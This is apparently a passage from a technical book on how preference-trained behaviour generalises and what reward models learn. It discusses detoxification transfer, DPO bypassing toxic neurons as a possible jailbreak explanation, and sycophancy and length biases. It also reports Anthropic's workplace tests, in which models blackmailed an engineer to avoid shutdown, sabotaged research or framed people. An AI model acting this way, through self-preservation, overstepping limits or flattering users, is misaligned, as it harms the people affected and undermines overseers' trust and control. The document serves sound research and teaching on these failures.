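Perspective API supports only widely used languages, so the experiment leaves out the languages where transfer should be weakest. The researchers also didn't examine whether abuse specific to one culture decreased, and a model can learn little from English comparisons about insults that don't exist in English.

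Other criteria have transferred less well. Li, Yong and Bach cite studies in which training a model to refuse malicious instructions in English carried over poorly to other languages, including Chinese, which has plenty of training text. They also cite work in which preference training mainly in English made models worse at answering questions in other languages, although an English reward model did help with summaries. Refusal may be harder to transfer because the model has to recognise a harmful purpose, even in a politely worded request, and give a different kind of reply, whereas making some words less likely may be enough to lower toxicity.

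### Bypassing toxic features

A model trained to avoid toxic text may still be able to produce it. Lee and colleagues examined GPT-2 medium before and after DPO on their toxicity comparisons. Its average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights hardly changed. The neurons that promote toxic words were still there, with almost identical vectors.

The neurons that promote toxic text were less active after training because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the representation of the text, so that it no longer matched the patterns that activate them. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic features instead of removing them. A small adjustment to the trained model restored its original level of toxicity without making its text less fluent. The researchers suggest that this helps explain jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do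 what its training discouraged, but they changed the model's weights and didn't test any jailbreaks.

The part of this account about toxic neurons turned out to be incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested it on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They set the most toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model to their post-DPO activity levels. This change alone produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

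The rest of the effect came from small changes throughout the network. After DPO, just over half of all neurons pushed less towards toxicity than before and the others pushed more, leaving a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied only the changes that pushed away from toxicity, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model and exceeded it in two. This confirms that the effect is widely distributed, but it doesn't explain much, because the researchers had selected the neurons by the direction of their change.

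The correction also weakens the neuron-level explanation of transfer between languages. Suppressing 36 multilingual neurons makes mGPT much less toxic, but DPO may lower toxicity mainly by other means, as it does in the four models Yang and colleagues studied, which didn't include mGPT. The broader explanation could still hold, because a shift spread over thousands of neurons can also transfer between languages if they share a direction for toxicity. The correlation with sentence matching supports this explanation without depending on any particular set of neurons.

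### From easy problems to hard ones

People can't supply good judgements on tasks that are too hard for them, so it would be useful if judgements on easy tasks carried over to harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) with MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems graded into five difficulty levels. They trained models on worked solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 and treated levels 4 and 5 as if nobody knew the answers.

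Imitation carried over reasonably well from easy problems to a test that included harder ones. A 34-billion-parameter model that imitated solutions only to easy problems answered 32.2% of the 500 test problems correctly, compared with 35.4% for one that imitated solutions from all five difficulty levels. With a different set of solutions, the gap was less than one percentage point. Because the test mixes all five levels, the gap on hard problems alone may have been larger.

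Sun and colleagues expected the ability to judge solutions to carry over better than the ability to produce them, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. They trained reward models on the easy problems to predict whether each step of a solution and its final answer were correct. The policy then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by its reward model score.

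These weighted votes were more accurate than simple majority votes, particularly on the hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5%. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained by reinforcement learning with the reward model reached 34.0%. The researchers report that training with human supervision only on easy problems could beat both imitation learning and reinforcement learning on final answers, even when those methods used the full range of problems.

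This shows that a learned score can remain useful on problems harder than any it was trained on. The implications for helpfulness are less clear. The labels marked steps as correct or incorrect, so people with different tastes had little to disagree about. Hard competition problems also consist largely of steps like those in easier problems, whereas good advice on a difficult legal dispute may depend on considerations that never come up in simple disputes.

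### From conversation to autonomous work

InstructGPT only wrote replies. Newer assistants also use tools to search files or send email, and can take many steps without asking a person. Preference training's clearest failure to carry over is in this kind of work.

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put AI models from several developers in fictional dilemmas at work. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic's own Claude 4 models were among those that misbehaved. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training, rather than to training that accidentally rewarded such behaviour or to a side effect of training for other skills. The great majority of Claude 4's training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness consisted of ordinary RLHF conversations without tool use, which had worked while people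 mainly used the models for chat. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour seems to have been tied to the character it played in training.

The researchers then looked for training data that would fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

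Kutasov and colleagues first trained on situations very similar to the tests. They generated thousands of them, collected responses, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their scores from the RLHF reward model worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe these scores were a poor measure of appropriate behaviour in these situations. If so, the learned criterion had failed to carry over, and more reinforcement learning against the same scores would not have fixed the problem.

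Next, they generated responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to act openly within society's rules. They removed these instructions before training. As in the first set, the assistant did nothing wrong in these transcripts, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger version with about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

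A dataset of only 3 million tokens did as well as one about 28 times larger. In the smaller dataset, a user faced the dilemma and asked the assistant for advice. For example, the user might be able to achieve a reasonable goal by getting around some form of oversight. The assistant used no tools and took no action itself, so the data was much less like the tests.

The quality of the advice was essential. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution for it. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so training on conversations about difficult choices did little alone.

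These results complicate the explanation that Claude 4 misbehaved because its preference data was nearly all chat. The advice data was also all chat, but it carried over very well, so ordinary chat data must have lacked something besides tools, perhaps hard ethical cases with good reasons for the answers.

Another experiment tested the gap in the training situations more directly. The researchers took reinforcement learning tasks about harmful requests and left the user's request unchanged, but added descriptions of tools that were never useful and made the system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) longer and more varied. Mixing in these tasks made the misbehaviour rate fall slightly but significantly faster. Either the tools or the system prompts could have been responsible, since the researchers changed both.

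Training a model on the same situations used to test it can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it then almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations very different from those in its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with newer methods.

Most of these comparisons used supervised fine-tuning because it is quick. Kutasov and colleagues say the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning, but they don't give matching figures. It is also harder to establish why Claude 4 misbehaved than to show that better data helps, because better data could help whatever the cause. Their best argument against the other explanations is that misbehaviour also decreased during reinforcement learning in a model without the new data, which is hard to explain if reinforcement learning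 caused the misbehaviour.

### Teaching the reason first

A model can learn the wrong reason for a behaviour even from good examples of it, and comparisons have the same ambiguity. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity by explaining the intended behaviour before showing any examples. They trained pretrained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave, and then on demonstrations.

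Their simplest test used preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Somebody could hold these preferences because they like affordable things or because they like American things. The researchers trained one model on documents that gave the first reason and another on documents that gave the second. They then trained both models to imitate the same conversations about cheese. When asked about subjects such as art, transport and fashion, the first model consistently preferred affordable items. The second more often took pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. The documents must therefore have determined what each model learned from the cheese conversations.

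The researchers then applied the method to the kind of workplace test that Claude 4 had failed. They wrote a spec that explains, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. The demonstrations were short conversations with no autonomous work. With both the documents and the demonstrations, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, both open models. Demonstrations with step-by-step reasoning but no documents lowered it to 48% and 14%. The documents alone were also much less effective than the combination.

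Much of the documents' benefit was that models needed fewer demonstrations. Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer for the same result. But with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B almost never misbehaved, even without the documents. The documents may therefore add little when a developer already has plenty of good examples, though by then the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

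The content of the spec also mattered. After training on a spec that contained only rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind each rule cut this to 2%, while adding a similar amount of text as more detailed rules cut it to 12%. Both additions lowered the overall rate of misbehaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar result with Claude. Training it on documents about its constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In both projects, what the model had learned before preference training affected how far that training carried over.

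### How training can improve one task and ruin another

A reward changes a policy only through the responses it scores. If one part of the policy handles the training prompts and another handles everything else, training can improve the first part without improving the second. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used a purpose-built model to show that training can even make the second part worse.

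In one experiment, researchers put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions. They invented two policies: Alice, who answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob, who does the reverse. Each response begins with the policy's name. The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-following model, to imitate equal numbers of responses from Alice and Bob, and it learned to respond as each about half the time.

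Suppose the model responds as Alice with probability w and as Bob with probability 1 − w, and that each gets about 60% of the questions right when willing to answer. Then

accuracy on A = 0.6w

accuracy on B = 0.6(1 − w)

At w = 0.5, both accuracies are 0.3. Suppose reinforcement learning then uses only questions labeled A and rewards each correct answer. Alice's average reward is 0.6, Bob's is zero and the whole model's is 0.3. Training makes behaviour with above-average reward more likely, so w rises towards 1, accuracy on A rises to 0.6 and accuracy on B falls to zero. Correct answers to questions labeled B disappear because only Bob gives them and he does badly on A, even though training never penalises those answers.

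In the actual experiment, accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model had almost stopped responding as Bob. Accuracy started above 0.30 because the researchers always took the most probable next token, which exaggerates small differences between the policies. When they sampled normally in a preliminary run, accuracy on A rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as the formula predicts.

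The trained model still knew the science. With label A, it answered nearly as many questions correctly as the original Gemma, which got 65% right. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model answered as Bob, and its accuracy with label A fell sharply.

The same pattern appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. In another version, the policies had no names, but one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Training on the questions that the Chinese-reasoning policy answered still made the model refuse nearly all the others.

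This setup is highly artificial, because the researchers deliberately taught the model to refuse, tied the refusals to an obvious label, and supplied two complete policies for training to choose between. In a further experiment, they labeled questions by year and trained the model on questions from 2025 and then 2026. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, but none of the supplied policies answered 2027 questions, so training had no such policy to select. Barzdukas and colleagues offer their examples as proof that a model can succeed in training and fail elsewhere even though it has the ability to succeed there. They say they don't expect the examples to look much like natural failures.

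An ordinary assistant would behave like the toy model only if it also had separate policies for, say, conversation and autonomous work. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves more under another name, which suggests that its policies are partly separate. Yet reinforcement learning on harmful requests in chat made Anthropic's models behave better in the workplace tests, where the toy model would have got worse. Detoxification training in English also lowered toxicity in Korean, though by less than in Spanish. In these cases, at least part of what training changed must affect how the models respond to both kinds of prompt.

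Developers could look for the toy model's pattern by testing an assistant on autonomous tasks throughout its chat training. If its behaviour in conversation improved while its behaviour with tools stayed the same, the training would not be reaching those tasks. If its behaviour with tools got steadily worse, chat training might be favouring a policy that behaves well only in conversation. A single test at the end of training could miss the difference, because it wouldn't show how the assistant behaved with tools beforehand.

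## What reward models learn in place of the criterion

Helpful answers tend to be longer, because an explanation takes more words than a dismissive reply. They also tend to sound confident, and they often agree with the user, since much of what users say about everyday matters is true. Because length, confidence and agreement correlate with helpfulness in the comparisons, a reward model could learn any of them instead.

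In each of the invented pairs below, a labeler picks the first response because it is more helpful.

| What the user thinks | First response | Second response | "Longer wins" picks | "Agreement wins" picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes is enough to hard-boil an egg (it is) | Says yes and explains how to cool and peel it | "No." | First | First |
| A polite note to a neighbour is fine to send (it is) | Says yes and suggests when to deliver it | "Too rude." | First | First |
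| Sydney is the capital of Australia | "It's Canberra." | Agrees, with three paragraphs about Sydney | Second | Second |
| Bleach and vinegar are safe to mix | Explains at length that this releases chlorine gas | "Yes, go ahead." | First | Second |

The first two pairs fit all three rules, so no number of similar pairs would show which rule the labelers followed. The Sydney pair is evidence against both correlates, and the bleach pair only against agreement.

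Suppose that 97 of every 100 comparisons resemble the first two pairs and the other three resemble the Sydney pair, and that labelers mistakenly pick the less helpful response 20% of the time. A reward model that ranks responses perfectly by helpfulness would match 80% of the labels, and one that only counts words would match 78.2%. A test on held-out comparisons could easily miss that difference. If every new prompt resembled the Sydney pair, the helpfulness model would still match 80% of the labels, but the word-counting model would match only 20%.

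This ambiguity should shrink as a team adds more pairs like the Sydney one, if the network can learn to recognise helpfulness well enough to benefit from them. The partial identifiability that Skalse and colleagues describe, by contrast, can remain even with unlimited data.

### Sixty-nine changes of task

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested which rules reward models learn. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with separate datasets for training and testing a reward model. The criterion was following instructions, so nearly every comparison paired a response that followed the instruction with one that didn't. Most of the results come from LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta.

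Some of the shifts simply made the test data very different from the training data. The researchers changed the subject, the language or the difficulty, or trained on pairs of poor responses and tested on pairs of better ones. Reward models generalised well across many of these shifts. One trained only on Python programming instructions was 84% accurate on questions about US history (a caption in the paper's appendix gives 90%). Another trained on easy visual pattern puzzles was 75% accurate on much harder ones.

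Other shifts tested for particular mistakes. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, but it includes a statement that anyone who did use capitals would receive $100. The correct response avoids capitals, but reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the one in capitals higher.

Models that had done well on the first kind of shift did badly on many of these probes. After training on Python, a reward model was only 59% accurate on questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 42%, worse than guessing, when the instruction was to give a wrong answer to a science question. A model trained on the pattern puzzles scored 13% on questions designed to catch hasty reasoning. When the researchers trained the same base model on examples of these three probes, it scored between 94% and 100%, so it was able to make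 the distinctions. The failures weren't uniform, since the model trained on pattern puzzles was 94% accurate at rejecting responses that repeated a user's mistake.

A model that had learned only to favour natural-looking text would do well on US history, because the accurate answer is usually also the more natural-looking one. High accuracy on a new subject shows that some useful rule carried over from Python, but that rule could be to favour a feature that happens to correlate with the criterion in both subjects.

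### A preference for ordinary text

Clymer and colleagues measured how ordinary a response looks by its perplexity, which is low when a language model gives the response's tokens high probability:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | all the text before it))

As a baseline, the researchers used the pretrained model, before any training on comparisons, and chose the response with lower perplexity. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

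This baseline did well on the same tests as the trained reward models (a correlation of 0.7). The reward model based on LLaMA-30B agreed with the baseline, which picks the response with lower perplexity, on 70% of test pairs, but was right on only 66%.

Reward models may have learned in training to favour low-perplexity responses, but the evidence is mixed. In the training data for the first kind of shift, the lower-perplexity response was correct 78% of the time. If the models had learned the preference from this data, they should have followed it more closely when it worked better in training, but that relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). When the researchers trained models on data where the lower-perplexity response was usually wrong, the link with the perplexity baseline disappeared but didn't reverse. Nothing built into a reward model should make it favour probable text, since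 its scoring layer starts with random weights.

Clymer and colleagues suggest, on evidence they consider weak, that features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable persona, may be more prominent in the network. This would fit the account in which comparisons select among concepts from pretraining, because the network also has concepts for features that correlate with the criterion. If "follows the instruction" and "sounds like a helpful person" both fit the comparisons, training may select the second. Larger models did no better on the probes on average, though they improved on the other shifts.

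The researchers then chose 15 difficult shifts and tried seven ways of training or prompting the model. The best, Mass Mean Shift, averages the network's activations on good responses and on bad ones, then scores new responses along the direction between the two averages. Even it was near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts. Standard fine-tuning was more accurate when the training and test data were of the same kind (94% against 86%), but it generalised less well on average.

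These were 2023 models trained on a few hundred comparisons, often with responses written by ChatGPT, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often a commercial reward model would fail. Wang and colleagues' newer models did better on some similar tests as their training data grew.

A reward model that is accurate on stored preference pairs may still give a poor reward in training. When Chang and colleagues prepared Amazon's 2026 training recipe, they checked an open reward model on three public preference datasets. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses was largest on HelpSteer3, at 6.7 points. Yet when they used HelpSteer3's prompts for reinforcement learning, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. They concluded that the reward model couldn't score responses to those prompts reliably.

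Adding comparisons that separate the criterion from a correlate sometimes helps a lot. Clymer and colleagues stopped a reward model from favouring responses that repeated a user's mistake by replacing six of its 650 training examples with examples from the test task. But the approach failed when the correlate was length. In one experiment, the preferred response was always shorter in the original training data and always longer in the test. The reward model kept choosing the shorter response even when 10% of its training examples favoured the longer one. The researchers suspect that it memorised the exceptions.

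### Length

In most preference data, longer responses win more often. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of this with 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model was told to write one better and one worse response.

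| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and score for the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after reinforcement learning | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

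The last row comes from grouping responses by length and measuring how much scores rose within each group. On WebGPT they hardly rose, so the policy gained nearly all its extra reward by writing longer answers.

The WebGPT labels favoured length only slightly, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. The shorter response won 44% of the time, so thousands of pairs contradicted a preference for longer responses. During training, the model's predictions remained uncertain for most pairs. Most of its confident predictions favoured the longer response, including most of the ones that were wrong.

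Training therefore needs pairs that separate the rules, but they may not be enough. A small model can easily detect length, whereas judging whether a long answer is accurate and well argued is much harder. If the model can't learn to make that judgment, "longer wins" remains the best rule it has, even when the rule is right only 56% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to responses of a chosen length. Simulated judges (language models used in place of people) preferred the resulting policies to the supervised ones 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. They preferred policies trained with the learned rewards to the supervised ones 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

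This suggests that the learned rewards added little. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but the result doesn't mean that they only cared about length. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the one trained with the learned reward. It also won more often than the longest of eight responses from the supervised model, which was longer but won only 48% of the time. When the policy was trained with the formula but without the KL penalty, its win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues think the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the required length.

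### Repairs for length

A length penalty is the most direct fix, because it lowers a long response's score before the policy learns from it. Singhal and colleagues tried this and three other changes to reinforcement learning. The changes usually made responses shorter than under ordinary RLHF, but they were always longer than the supervised model's. Training with the penalty succeeded only on RLCD, where the judges preferred the ordinary RLHF policy to the one trained with the penalty 56% of the time.

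A length penalty can correct a reward model that gives length too much weight, but it can't add a feature the model never learned. If a score mostly measures length, subtracting length leaves mostly noise.

The researchers also removed pairs from the training data until longer and shorter responses won equally often. The result was different for each of the three datasets.

- On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, little better than guessing.
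- On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed (from 0.67 to 0.62), and the judges preferred the ordinary RLHF policy.
- On Stack, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. The policy nevertheless wrote shorter answers than the supervised model, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF policy's 57% of the time.

The Stack result shows that a reward model can do better without length as a cue when it can learn other features instead. Technical answers may have more of these features.

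Another repair added pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt was labelled better than a good response to a different prompt. The second response is well written but irrelevant, so only relevance explains the label. This lowered the correlation with length on all three datasets, to between 0.35 and 0.43, without reducing accuracy. But judges comparing the trained policies favoured the new one on Stack and the old one on RLCD, and were about evenly split on WebGPT.

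In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models explicit measures of length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, ten text-only models all scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best model with the added features reached 0.84. However, the test labels came from the same dataset, so if those labels are biased towards a correlate of the criterion, such as length, a model can predict them better by relying on that correlate more.

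Length remains a practical problem in 2026. In a dataset of people's votes on chatbot responses, Chang and colleagues found that preferred responses averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624. Their own policy had also become wordier in earlier training stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. In the final stage, they reduced the scores of overlong responses only when those scores were positive. Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the scale, so they don't determine which long responses escape the penalty. The policy improved in this stage, but that result doesn't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the penalty.

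### Formatting and confident tone

Longer answers often come with headings, bullet points, bold type and emojis. Lambert calls this combination "chattiness" in *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his book. He compares answers from Tülu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, before and after preference training. Both versions give similar information when asked what RLHF is. The later version's answer is longer and uses numbered points, with separate lists of applications and challenges, even though its training used a form of DPO designed to control length.

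A developer can easily change an answer's formatting without changing its content. For example, they can turn a numbered list into a paragraph, ask labelers to compare the two, and add the result to the training data. They can also pair a well-formatted answer that contains a mistake with a plain, correct one.

Confidence is harder to separate from helpfulness, because good answers often are confident and people can't always tell whether the confidence is justified. The study of features in a small reward model, described earlier, found one that lowered the score for "I don't know". This penalty is sensible when the answer is easy to find, but harmful when the alternative is a guess.

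To separate correctness from confidence, developers would pair a hesitant correct answer with a confident wrong one. A program can balance a dataset by length without understanding the text, but someone has to know the answer to label this pair properly. If labelers judge by tone because they can't check the facts, more labels from the same people will teach the reward model to favor confidence more strongly. Developers need labelers with expertise, time or access to sources, or else prompts whose answers the developers already know.

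### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons in terms of 23 features. A statistical model based on these features predicted which response people preferred 71.3% of the time, about as accurately as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthful responses also did better, other things being equal.

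Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for comments. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

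The 95% figure partly reflects how the researchers built the test. They used another Anthropic reward model to choose each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts, whereas a person wrote the brief correction. Both kinds of correction were true, so the large difference between their results suggests that the reward model gave higher scores for explanation as well as for truth. The 45% figure is better evidence of a problem with agreement, because the truthful response in that comparison also included an explanation.

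Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The misconception was someone else's, so they had no belief of their own to defend, and they couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes may therefore show how hard it is to recognise a persuasive falsehood, rather than a wish to be agreed with.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three preference datasets. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how much each response agreed with it. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

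| User's claim | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena collects users' votes on a public website, while Community Alignment sampled annotators from five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people don't have a strong general preference for agreement, and that much of the preference they do have is appropriate. They also point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, people can prefer agreement for good reasons, and a reward model trained on their choices can still learn that agreement itself is good. The invented pairs about the egg and the note have the same problem.

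Their results may be more concerning than the small gaps suggest. When one response agreed more than the other, it won about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's comparisons and Chatbot Arena. Singhal and colleagues found a slightly weaker preference for length in WebGPT, but the reward model still relied heavily on length. Agreement is probably harder to detect than length, so reward models may not exaggerate it as much, but a weak preference in the labels could still produce a strong one in the scores.

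Most sycophancy may arise before preference training, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

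This is good evidence that reward models don't cause all of a policy's sycophancy. It doesn't show that their scores are sound, because a reward that consistently penalised inappropriate agreement should have reduced sycophancy, and sycophancy usually changed little. Human preferences could also have an indirect effect if other assistants already trained on preferences wrote some of the demonstrations.

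Prompting a reward model for truthfulness can reduce its bias towards agreement. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. When choosing among several responses, the reward model then consistently picked less sycophantic ones than it had without the exchange. This required no new labels, so the reward model must already have represented something close to truthfulness but given it too little weight by default.

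The modified reward model still chose sycophantic responses much more often than a judge that always preferred the truth would have. The researchers prompted a policy to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions. The original reward model chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, and the truth-preferring judge would have reduced this to about 25%.

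Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data for each kind of claim and rebalancing it where the agreeing response is preferred too often. This is more work than balancing for length because somebody must first decide which claims are valid, and labelers may disagree about that on contested moral questions.

### Written criteria and judges that reason first

A developer can use a rubric to give the judge rules it would otherwise have to infer from comparisons. For example, the rules might be that a correct one-line answer beats a wrong page-long one, or that agreeing with a false claim counts against a response. The developer can also read the rubric and correct it.

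But a rubric can also reintroduce a correlate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a language-model judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they wrote one rubric that emphasised it and one that downplayed it, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the downplaying ones.

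That effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately looked for troublesome values. When they picked values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. The experiment still shows how a well-meant criterion can go wrong. "Be supportive" usually favours helpful responses, but it also favours agreeing with someone who needs to hear that they're mistaken.

Some judges write an analysis before giving a score. This reasoning improved language models' judgements in the Constitutional AI experiments, and it should help most when a judge would otherwise reward a correlate of the criterion because it hadn't checked the content. In the Sydney example, a judge that first works out the capital of Australia should be less likely to reward the extra paragraphs.

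Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a grader that works in a similar order. It first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and then decides whether the response challenges or endorses it. It agreed with the majority of three researchers on 275 of 299 examples, and with a panel of experts on 92.9% of another 99. These results suggest that a judge can distinguish appropriate agreement from sycophancy when its instructions separate the two questions. However, the study used the grader only to measure responses, not to reward them, and a policy trained against it might learn to exploit its errors.

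Reasoning also can't help a judge that doesn't know the facts, and may only give it a more elaborate justification for the wrong choice. Reasoning can't correct a bad standard either, so a judge that reasons carefully about which response is more supportive may favour agreement even more consistently.

### When style is part of the answer

Lambert argues that style is part of what RLHF should teach, because style and information are intertwined and retelling familiar material well can have great value. He attributes the high Chatbot Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 models to their more enjoyable personality, and notes that they were more succinct than other models of their time. On this view, a reward model that favours clear structure or a pleasant tone has learned part of helpfulness.

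The argument holds when the style changes what a reader can do with the answer. Someone repairing a bicycle will find numbered steps easier to follow than the same steps in a dense paragraph, and a nervous patient may understand a kind explanation better than a curt one. Extra length can also be useful, as in Lambert's example of Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model whose answers grew longer in preference training in a way that helped the people rating them.

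Rewarding style fails when the reward doesn't depend on the content. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer about the capital of France raised one reward model's score, though it made the answer no more useful. Lambert himself says that many developers went too far in rewarding style. People who judge quickly can mistake a long answer for a thorough or trustworthy one, and some models improved on automatic chat tests while getting worse at mathematics or coding. For the open model Olmo 3, developers chose a final version with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over versions that did best on chat tests.

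The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much weight to give style. Removing the entire effect of length from a score would penalise necessary explanation along with padding. AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic chat tests, use a linear correction for length, which reduces the incentive to write more but doesn't separate useful extra paragraphs from padding.

A developer could check the weight directly with four versions of the bicycle instructions, combining correct or incorrect steps with clear or clumsy presentation. The reward model should score the clear, correct version highest, and the clumsy, correct version above the clear one that leaves the brakes disconnected.

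## What happens when training pushes hard on an imperfect score

A reward model can rank nearly every ordinary pair of responses correctly and still be a poor target for training. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they are good or merely overrated by the reward model. The more strongly training optimises the score, the more overrated responses it produces. Eventually true quality falls while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

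Adding one reply to the barking dog example is enough to produce this effect. Let D now be several paragraphs that praise the user's patience and give no advice, instead of the curt order used earlier. The reference policy writes D once in 1,000 attempts, and the probability of C, the insult, falls to 0.299 so that the total stays at 1. The reward model gives D a score of 3, but D's true value to the user is −0.5. The other three scores are correct.

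On pairs drawn from the reference policy, this reward model looks very accurate. It wrongly ranks D above A and B, but those pairs make up only about 14 in every 10,000. Its average error over the reference policy's responses is 0.0035 points. The table shows the best policy for three values of β, the weight on the penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

| | Probability of A | Probability of D | KL divergence | Mean score | Mean true value |
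|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| β = 1 | 48% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| β = 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 0.94 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| β = 0.25 | 33% | 66% | 4.38 | 2.47 | 0.17 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 still helps the user, because good advice replaces evasion faster than flattery becomes more common. At β = 0.25, the mean score is the highest in the table, but the user is worse off than with no training. D scores 1.5 points more than A, so training multiplies D's probability relative to A's by e^(1.5/β). That factor is 4.5 at β = 1 and 403 at β = 0.25, which is enough to overcome a starting disadvantage of 200 to 1.

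### The square root of the divergence

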